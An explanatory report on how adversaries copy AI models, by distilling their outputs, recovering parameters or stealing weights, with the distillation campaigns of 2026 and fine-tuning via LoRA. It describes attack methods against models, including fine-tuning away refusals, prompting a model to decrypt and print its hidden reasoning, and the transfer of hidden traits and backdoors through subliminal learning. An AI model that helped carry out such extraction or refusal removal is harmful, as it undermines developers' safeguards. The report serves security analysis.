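# When an adversary needs an AI model's parameters and when a copy of its behaviour is enough

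## Parameters, behaviour and the kinds of copy between them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of stored numbers called parameters, or weights. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the sequence of arithmetic operations, and training then sets the parameters. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, typically has billions of them. Finding good values takes a great deal of computing, data and skill, so many companies keep the parameters secret and sell only the model's answers.

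Someone who wants such a model without the owner's consent can train another model on its answers, compute some of its parameters from those answers, or steal the file that stores the parameters. Training on answers, which researchers call distillation, produces a behavioural copy, a separate model that gives similar outputs without sharing the original's parameters. This can be enough for a firm that wants a cheap substitute for a rival's product. An adversary who wants to alter a particular model, or find out how it works, may need the parameters themselves.

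### How a model computes

Current AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers connected in a chain. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds numbers called biases, and passes each result through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a network with a single unit, or neuron, might compute 3·ReLU(2x − 4). Its parameters are the weights 2 and 3 and the bias −4. For the input x = 5, the neuron gives ReLU(6) = 6 and the network outputs 18. For x = 1, the neuron gives 0. These intermediate results, 6 and 0, are called activations, and they change with the input while the parameters stay the same.

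A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its last layer computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token based on these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Training starts from random parameter values and improves them by gradient descent. The training program measures the model's error on some examples and computes the gradient, which is how fast the error would change if each parameter moved a little. It then shifts every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Gradients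 can also be computed with respect to the input instead of the parameters. They then show how to alter an input to push the output in a chosen direction, and many attacks rely on this.

Customers usually reach a company's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send inputs and receive outputs. This is called black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast it with white-box access, which lets a user read the weights, activations and gradients and fine-tune the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares the model to a car. An auditor with black-box access can crash-test the car, and one who holds the weights can also inspect every component.

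An outsider can have many levels of access to a model short of holding its parameters. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists five kinds of output an outsider might see from a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of several labels. From least to most revealing, they are the top label alone, the top label with its probability, the top few labels with their probabilities, all labels with their probabilities, and the raw output. Someone who holds the parameters can compute all of these. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a user cannot copy the parameters but can still work on the model's internals by running any procedure, including fine-tuning, through an intermediary.

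### Degrees of copying

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defined four goals for someone copying a model: task accuracy, fidelity, functional equivalence and exact extraction. Two more goals belong between functional equivalence and an identical file, because an adversary may get the right parameters in rearranged or rounded form.

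| Degree | What has to match the original | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Similar task accuracy | The share of correct answers on some task | Which answers are wrong |
| Fidelity | The outputs on a chosen range of inputs, mistakes included | Outputs on other inputs; all the parameters |
| Functional equivalence | The output on every possible input | The parameters |
| Parameter recovery | The parameters, up to rearrangements that leave all outputs unchanged | The order and scale of the stored numbers |
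| Approximate parameters | Each stored number, roughly | The outputs, more or less according to the rounding |
| Bit-exact copy | Every stored number, to the last bit | Nothing in the file |

A copy's accuracy is the probability that its answer is correct, and its fidelity is the probability that its answer matches the original's, right or wrong. If the original labels a photograph of a wolf "dog", an accurate copy should answer "wolf" and a faithful one "dog". Two models can have similar accuracy and still disagree often. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports that compressing language models changed their accuracy on seven benchmark tasks by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

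A fidelity figure also means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on labels from the original. The copies agreed with the original on about 93% of ordinary test images, 67% of images altered to cause errors, and 60% of random-noise inputs.

Functional equivalence does away with the choice of inputs by demanding agreement on all of them. Nobody can confirm that by sampling. Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking it is NP-hard in general even for someone who has both sets of weights in hand, so no known method is fast in every case. It is nevertheless the most that a model's outputs can ever establish. (In practice outsiders get much less from a large model: Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judged complete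 parameter recovery impractical at billions of parameters.)

### Why behaviour does not fix the parameters

Suppose an outsider knew the output of 3·ReLU(2x − 4) for every x. Since 2x − 4 is 2(x − 2), and since doubling a number doubles its positive part, ReLU(2x − 4) equals 2·ReLU(x − 2). Hence

3·ReLU(2x − 4) = 6·ReLU(x − 2).

The expressions 3·ReLU(2x − 4) and 6·ReLU(x − 2) have different parameters, but both are zero up to x = 2 and then rise with slope 6. Multiplying the weight and bias inside the ReLU by any positive number, and dividing the weight outside by the same number, gives another set of parameters for the same function. For example, doubling the inside of the first expression and halving the outside gives 1.5·ReLU(4x − 8). Since all these versions return the same output for every input, an adversary can't use queries to tell them apart.

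In larger networks, the neurons within a layer can also be reordered without changing the output. For example, a layer with two neurons might compute 6·ReLU(x − 2) + 5·ReLU(x + 1). Swapping the two neurons changes where each number is stored in the file, but the sum stays the same. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and real layers have thousands of neurons.

Language models have a third kind of freedom, inside the operation called attention, which sets how strongly the processing of each token draws on the other tokens. Let X be a table with one row of activations per token. The layer multiplies X by a matrix A to get a query vector for each token and by a matrix B to get a key vector. The score between two tokens is the product of one's query with the other's key, so the whole table of scores is

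(XA)(XB)ᵀ = X·A·Bᵀ·Xᵀ,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Now pick any invertible matrix P, and replace A by AP and B by B(P⁻¹)ᵀ. The new scores are X·A·P·P⁻¹·Bᵀ·Xᵀ. P and its inverse cancel, and every score is what it was before. This short proof appears in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026). Each query and each key has changed, often beyond recognition, but the layer uses them only through their product. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the corresponding result for the two matrices that carry information onward once the scores are set, and notes that the parallel attention units of a layer, its heads, can also trade places.

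How much freedom this leaves depends on the architecture. If queries have 128 entries, P contains 16,384 numbers, and almost any values will work. But many models encode the position of tokens by rotating queries and keys, and most choices of P would interfere with that rotation. Bento (2026) explains in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* that these models allow only one rotation and one positive rescaling in each two-dimensional plane. With 128 entries, there are 64 planes and therefore 128 free numbers per head, which still allows infinitely many parameter sets with identical behaviour.

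Mathematicians call such a transformation a functional symmetry. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) defines it as a reversible change of the parameters that preserves the function the model represents. The results surveyed in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) differ on whether behaviour determines the parameters apart from the known symmetries. It does for networks built on the smooth function tanh, under known conditions, but ReLU networks can have further, hidden ambiguities. For instance, ReLU(0·x + 0) and ReLU(0·x − 1) are both zero everywhere, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. A functionally equivalent copy may therefore not count as parameter recovery, even in the table's generous sense.

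The ambiguity doesn't matter to an adversary who only runs the model, since the outputs are the same. It also doesn't affect attacks that follow the gradient with respect to the input, since the slope in x is 6 for both 3·ReLU(2x − 4) and 6·ReLU(x − 2). It does matter if the adversary trains the model further, because the same training step can change the two forms by different amounts. Both output 6 at x = 3. One gradient step of size 0.01 to raise that output turns 3·ReLU(2x − 4) into 3.02·ReLU(2.09x − 3.97), which gives 6.95 at x = 3. The same step turns 6·ReLU(x − 2) into 6.01·ReLU(1.18x − 1.94), which gives 9.62.

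Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, found the same effect in real models, with larger consequences. Kim rescaled the queries and keys of a text classifier so that its predictions stayed identical, then used the size of the parameter gradients to choose 22 attention heads to delete from each version. The two lists differed in four heads. One trimmed model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about chance for a task with two answers. Bringing the paired matrices to a common scale first is a fairly easy remedy, and it led to the same choices for both versions in every test. That suggests the symmetries are mostly a nuisance to someone who has recovered a model's parameters. They become an obstacle if the adversary wants to apply weight changes computed for the original file, because those changes fit only the original's order and scale.

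### Two distances, one in outputs and one in parameters

Having a model's approximate parameters does not guarantee a close copy of its behaviour, although the table's order suggests that each kind of copy includes those above it. To save memory, engineers often round each weight to fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, and a thief with limited bandwidth might do the same. Rounding changes the model's outputs. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how often a compressed model's most probable next token differs from the original's. At an extreme 2 bits per weight, it differed 94–100% of the time. A well-trained student (a model that learns from another's answers) can easily match the original more often than that, and so behave more like it than a copy rounded this heavily.

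A student model's parameters show no relation to its teacher's. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a score for whether two models descend from the same weights. It multiplies the matrices at either end of a layer's internal branch, removes the part that any trained network would show, and compares the remainder across the two models. On small language models of about 30 million parameters, copies that had been fine-tuned, pruned or rounded to 8 or 6 bits scored near 1. Students trained to imitate the same models scored near 0, no higher than unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) also counts a distilled model as independent of its teacher. Its tests linked the leaked model Miqu-70B to Llama 2-70B, and detected another model's parent even after 750 billion more tokens of training.

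Compressing a copy of a model's parameters can still damage its internal features. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tracked several thousand features of Gemma-2-2B, which are patterns of activation that interpretability researchers associate with particular concepts. With simple rounding, 99% of the features kept nearly the same pattern at 8 bits, 51% at 6 bits and 12% at 4 bits. The remaining features were blurred at 6 bits but none was badly damaged, while at 4 bits more than half were. A moderately compressed file therefore keeps much of the original's internal organisation even where its answers drift, but a severely compressed one may preserve neither the organisation nor the answers. More careful rounding methods than Duan's exist and may preserve more.

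A copy's closeness to the original can therefore be measured in two ways, by its parameters or by its outputs. Shuffling a network's neurons without changing its function leaves the outputs identical, though the parameter file looks nothing like the original. In a copy with rounded parameters, each number is close to the original, but the answers don't match perfectly. Which measure matters depends on what the adversary wants.

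### Theft and reconnaissance

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) sorts adversaries by motive. Some are motivated by theft and want their own model that does the same work as the API, so they can stop paying for it. Others are motivated by reconnaissance and want to learn about a particular model that somebody else runs, perhaps because they plan to attack it.

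Their illustration uses a simple classifier, a straight line meant to separate red crosses from blue dots. The original model's line, drawn in blue, puts two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A green line close to it gives every point the same label as the original does, including the four errors. An orange line labels every point correctly. A thief should prefer the orange line because it is more accurate than the original, but someone on reconnaissance should prefer the green one because the orange line doesn't reproduce the original's four errors.

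Adversaries often use reconnaissance to find a model's failures. An adversary who prepares a deceptive input on a copy needs it to fool the original too. Jagielski and colleagues add the case of someone trying to learn whether a given person's record was in the training data. That attack relies on small differences in the model's confidence, so a copy helps only to the extent that it reproduces them. Even the copy shown by the green line, which matches the original's blue line on the points drawn, would label a new point differently if it fell between the two lines.

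The distinction grew out of work on classifiers, and some adversaries of language models don't fit it well. Someone who wants to run a model at home with its refusals removed is motivated by theft and doesn't care about the original's quirks, but has to change parameters, unlike someone who only wants free answers. Reconnaissance also covers different needs. An adversary looking for inputs that break a rival's model may need only a decent substitute, while one trying to establish what the developer hid inside it is investigating one specific set of weights.

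Two questions distinguish these cases better than motive does. The first is whether the adversary needs to read or change the model's internals, or only needs its outputs. The second is whether the result must hold for the original model or only for a copy the adversary controls. Someone removing a model's refusals has to change its internals, but can use any sufficiently capable copy. A fraudster designing a payment to evade a bank's detection model may well read the gradients of an imitation they built, but the payment still has to get past the model the bank is running.

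## What distillation copies and what it misses

An adversary who wants a model's abilities but doesn't need its parameters can try distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of the target model, the "teacher". The student learns only what the teacher's outputs contain. How good it becomes depends on the prompts, how much of each output the adversary can see, and what the student could already do.

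### From prompts to a trained student

The adversary first chooses prompts that bring out the ability it wants to copy. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, did this in two ways when they imitated OpenAI's ChatGPT. For a narrow copy that could answer factual questions, they repeatedly showed ChatGPT five sample questions with answers and asked for similar ones, until they had 6,000. For a broad copy, they didn't need to query ChatGPT because they gathered answers that were already online, including about 50,000 conversations from a website where users shared them.

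The adversary next collects the target model's answers, usually removes duplicates and obvious failures, and trains the student on the remaining prompts and answers. The student normally starts as a base model, which has already learned language and general knowledge from a huge body of text, so this training is fine-tuning.

What the student tries to minimise depends on what the teacher returns. At some point in a text, let p_T(v) be the teacher's probability that the next token is v, and p_S(v) the student's. If the adversary can see all the teacher's probabilities, the natural loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

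KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) · log[p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the adversary sees only the token y that the teacher actually wrote, the loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_S(y).

For example, suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.07. With text alone, the loss is 0.69 if the teacher wrote the first token and 1.39 if it wrote either of the others. Over many draws, the text-only loss averages 0.97, which is the same 0.07 plus 0.90 from the teacher's randomness. The student can't change the 0.90, so both losses push it towards the same probabilities.

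An API that returns only text therefore doesn't change the goal, but it makes each answer far less informative. At each position, the student gets one sampled token instead of the teacher's whole probability distribution. Long texts seldom repeat a context, so the student rarely gets a second sample from the same distribution. A token with a probability of 1% appears about once in a hundred samples.

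An adversary who has only the teacher's text also can't use some better methods. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) divided both models' logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the teacher's less likely answers count for more, but the adversary needs the logits, or at least the full probabilities, to apply it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) let the student write the text and used the teacher's probabilities at every position to correct the student. (Their loss swaps the two models in the formula above.) This method, called on-policy distillation, trains the student on the situations its own mistakes lead to. A less demanding variant keeps only the teacher's few most likely tokens at each position. Training on text does have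 the advantage of working between any two models, whereas comparing probabilities token by token requires vocabularies that at least overlap.

### Why traces and grades are worth more than answers

The answer to a difficult mathematics problem may be a single number. A student model trained on only the problem and the number has to find the method itself, and may just memorise the pair. The reasoning trace, which is the text the teacher model writes while working, can run to thousands of tokens. The student is trained to predict each of them, which teaches it what to try next, including how to notice an error and go back.

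An adversary can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times and training makes the better attempts more likely, so something has to judge which attempts were better. A short program can check a sum, but some tasks take a very capable model to judge. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language while preserving every feature. Because the grades are for the student's own work, they correct mistakes that the teacher's answers would never contain. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, from an industry body of AI developers, adds that adversaries ask for the teacher's full grading method, or have the teacher criticise and improve a draft chain of reasoning.

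Developers know that traces are valuable, so many show customers only a summary. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, OpenAI tested how much these summaries withhold. A teacher from its Astra class of models carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the teacher's full traces and another on the summaries that users see, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. The results below, in per cent, come from 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test.

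| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, small budget | 18.0 | 13.6 |

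The budget is how much a student may write before answering, about 520,000 weighted tokens at the largest setting and 16,000 at the small one. The full traces clearly helped when the budget was large but hurt when it was small, perhaps because the student trained on them had learned to think at length and ran out of tokens.

OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits the transfer of capability. That seems right, but an adversary with enough computing power and practice tasks can still get quite far by training a student on summaries and then applying reinforcement learning. A student trained this way scored higher on both tests than the student trained on full traces had scored before reinforcement learning. The experiment used one student model and one training recipe, and OpenAI has said it will try others.

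### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues tested how closely a student network can match its teacher. They started with an easy task, training a small network to recognise handwritten digits by copying another with the same architecture. Given enough examples, the student agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time. They then tried a larger teacher and student, again with matching architectures, on photographs in 100 categories. More training images raised the agreement, but it stayed far below 99%.

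The student had exactly as many parameters as the teacher, so its size did not prevent a close match. Stanton and colleagues considered two other explanations. The teacher's answers on one set of images may not determine its answers on others, and gradient descent may fail to find a close match even on the training images. They identified the second as a key reason, since the students gave different answers from their teachers even on the examples they had trained on. In the photograph test, closer copying made the student less accurate. That student had started out more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only when the copy is imperfect. When the teacher was a group of three networks that outperformed any single one, closer copying went with higher accuracy, though only loosely.

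Agreement figures need a control, because accurate models agree with each other anyway. If one model is right on 75% of questions and another on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues suggest training a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. The first student's agreement with its teacher is evidence of copying only to the extent that it exceeds the second student's agreement with that same teacher.

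*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. Distillation brought students' reasoning closer to their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this closeness correlated only weakly with the students' performance. Distillation is therefore more useful to an adversary who wants a capable model than to one who needs the teacher's particular errors.

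For a while, it was unclear whether language-model students become capable at all. Paid raters judged about 70% of the answers from the best ChatGPT imitations of 2023 to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model on automatic tests of factual knowledge, coding or problem solving. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but very little of its knowledge. A narrow copy, which imitated ChatGPT on only one kind of question, did much better and soon approached ChatGPT's accuracy on those questions. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

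Those students saw at most 150 million tokens of chat answers, and Gudibande and colleagues thought broad imitation would need an amount of data closer to that used in the original training. Distillers have since moved much closer to that scale. For the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, CNAS cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is at least a thousand times as much as the earlier students saw, and it includes a good deal of reasoning and agentic work. CNAS also reports that the research group Epoch AI found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks in some publicly available distilled models. The pessimism of 2023 was justified for small collections of chat answers, but it doesn't apply to campaigns of this size.

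The importance of the prompts has held up better. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) studied DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls. Students trained on its outputs improved in financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American base model they started from. The study comes from CTGT, a company that markets AI to financial firms. The financial improvement may not have come from the teacher, because a model trained on its own outputs reached the same financial score as one taught by the more advanced Chinese model.

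### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students usually learn only what the text shows, but they can sometimes pick up a trait that it doesn't show. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now tended to name the teacher's. The effect did not appear when the student was built on a different base model.

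A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student began with the same parameters, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ. A gradient step of size η that shrinks the squared difference moves the student by η·JᵀJΔ. To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's own move, take the inner product of the two:

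Δᵀ(η·JᵀJΔ) = η·‖JΔ‖².

A square is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. This holds for any input, even a list of numbers. If the two models started from different parameters, the argument fails at the first step, because the difference in outputs no longer comes from a small Δ that both models could share.

Later work has relaxed this condition. Tang and colleagues compared small models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. They measured how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and by how much. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the student exceeded every control in 97% of training runs, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and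 the data order differed, 19% exceeded every control and the median gain was 0.8 points. Some preference therefore transfers between unrelated models, but usually very little. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals would transfer between two larger models, from the OLMo and Qwen families, and found no transfer in either direction.

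Even between related models, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in a Qwen model when they trained a small add-on to the weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training and up to 50% afterwards, but in 13% or less when they removed the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of their much smaller model, so whether the effect requires an add-on remains disputed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that hidden backdoors can also pass between models in this way.

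A rival company normally trains its own base model, and the owner of a closed model doesn't release the base. A student model built on a different base will learn little beyond what the closed model's answers contain. An adversary who hopes to copy a commercial model's hidden habits this way is likely to be disappointed, but one who only wants a product has less to worry about.

### The campaigns of 2026

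In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column below divides Lambert's token estimate in proportion to the number of exchanges, as if all exchanges were equally long.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Rough share of tokens |
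|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against set criteria, rewording of politically sensitive answers | 1–4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | 30–80 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | 120–310 billion |

The split is important because CNAS argues that the tokens, even divided among the three companies, exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune its reasoning model R1. For MiniMax that is about right. DeepSeek's own share comes out below 6.4 billion. Its prompts may still have been worth more than their number suggests, since some used Claude as a grader and others asked it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. (Reasoning that a model writes out afterwards may differ from the trace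 it actually followed, but it can still serve as training data.)

Anthropic based its accusations on internet addresses, shared payment methods and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This is fairly strong evidence that the companies were collecting answers for training, but it can't show how much of the material they used or what difference it made. OpenAI told a congressional committee of similar conduct by DeepSeek employees, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

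The next large case concerned a model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's system gives customers in encrypted form. In July 2026 some users copied this encrypted text from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out in plain text. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, nobody broke the encryption itself. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and suspected 15,000 users by 28 July, when the company says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI has not said how many of these attempts succeeded. By November it was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI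 model distillation* (2026).

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. OpenAI's account gives outsiders much less evidence to assess than Anthropic's does.

The US government made the broadest accusation after the July campaign but before OpenAI's report on it. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. It puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024, and calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

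Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve came out later, including Grok 4 in July 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The last two also fall outside the advisory's own period. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept issuing updates under the V3 name during 2025, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation under such licences as authorised. These problems don't disprove the campaigns, which the American companies documented separately, but they make the advisory poor evidence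 for which teacher contributed to which student.

The accused side has mostly disputed the significance of distillation. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended it in talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official quoted in the story considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

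Other critics accused Anthropic of double standards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that commentators pointed to accusations about Anthropic's own data collection, including a case over scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg also notes that Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The complaint is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place or worked. CNAS thinks they must have worked, because competitive firms would be unlikely to keep paying for something useless. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much distillation helped.

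### What the open-weight gap can show

Most of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so people sometimes use the gap between the best open-weight and closed models to measure what distillation achieves. That gap is now small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone.

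Distillation would produce a lag of a few months, because the student's developer has to wait for the teacher's release, collect answers and train. But a company that did all its own research with fewer chips would also lag, so we can't tell from the length of the delay whether a company used distillation. American agencies accuse Moonshot, but not Amazon, of distilling Claude, so Moonshot's three-month lead over Amazon could be the benefit of distillation. It could equally come from better research at Moonshot, or from Amazon's decision to aim for a cheap, fast model.

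The pattern of strengths is also inconclusive. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software engineering than on abstract puzzles. This could be because distillation transfers technical skills most easily, or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into the skills that earn money. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. According to CNAS, that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale, and outsiders don't have the data.

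The gap sets an upper limit on the disadvantage of lacking the leading companies' weights. Developers without them can use some mixture of distillation and their own work to offer models about as good as those the companies sold a few months earlier.

### Capability to use or sell

An adversary who wants to use a model or sell access to it may need only a student. They can run the student without paying the teacher's developer or asking permission, and can change it however they like. The student will probably also lack many of the teacher's refusals, since the adversary can leave those out of the training data.

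Training the copy takes little computing. For a model of a given size, training cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base of R1, gives 14.8 trillion tokens of initial training and a total cost of $5.6 million. At that rate, one pass over R1's 6.4 billion fine-tuning tokens would cost about $2,400, and even 400 billion tokens would cost about $150,000. Buying the answers can cost more than training on them. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 400 billion would cost $4 million, although the NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies saving money by sharing subscriptions bought in bulk.

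The expensive parts are the base model and the reinforcement learning. The advisory calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, and the figure also leaves out earlier research. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale depends on advanced chips, while CNAS emphasises that it reduces the demand on Chinese developers' chips, since American servers generate the data. These claims can both be true, because a distiller saves the computing needed to produce good examples but still needs a strong student model to train on them and, for the best results, a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards. An adversary who can't afford to train a base model can download one, but then inherits its limits.

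Distillation works only if the teacher's answers reach the outside world. The ChatGPT imitators of 2023 showed that an adversary doesn't need an account if enough other people publish what the model wrote. If a developer keeps a model for internal use, an adversary can collect at most a few published results, such as a proof or a program, which are far too little to train on. The nearest substitute is a weaker public model that the developer has distilled from the secret one. An adversary who wants the secret model's full capability before its release has to steal the weights or build an equally capable model.

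## When further training needs the original weights

Distillation produces a new model, but some adversaries want to change an existing one, for instance to stop it refusing requests or to make it better at one kind of task. They do this by fine-tuning, which requires access to some model's parameters. They can get this access without theft by using a fine-tuning service, which some owners sell, by distilling a student model of their own, or by downloading an open-weight model. Stealing weights is worthwhile only if they contain something the adversary can't get in these other ways.

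### What fine-tuning does to the parameters

Let θ be the full list of a model's parameters and L(θ) its average error on a set of training examples. One step of fine-tuning replaces θ by

θ − η·∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The examples define what counts as an error. If they are conversations in which the assistant complies with every request, a refusal is an error, and each step makes refusals less likely. Developers use the same procedure, with different examples, to teach the model to refuse in the first place.

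Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a cheaper method that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d and k. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers, but with r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B and A form an adapter, the kind of add-on that Nief and colleagues used in their experiments on subliminal learning. In their version, the user also multiplies BA by α/r and chooses α to control how strongly the adapter changes the model.

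The adapter is small, but nobody can train it without the large matrices. Let G be the table of how fast the error changes with each entry of W. By the chain rule, and leaving out the factor α/r, the gradient is G·Aᵀ for B and Bᵀ·G for A. To find G, the training program has to run the examples forward through the whole network, then work backwards from the error using the frozen weights. A model's text answers don't contain G, so whoever runs the training, the adversary or the owner, must hold the weights.

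When a model's owner runs the further training, the owner can check the data. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs and picks a few settings, such as the learning rate. The owner runs classifiers over the data and rejects datasets with too much harmful content. The tuned model stays on the owner's servers.

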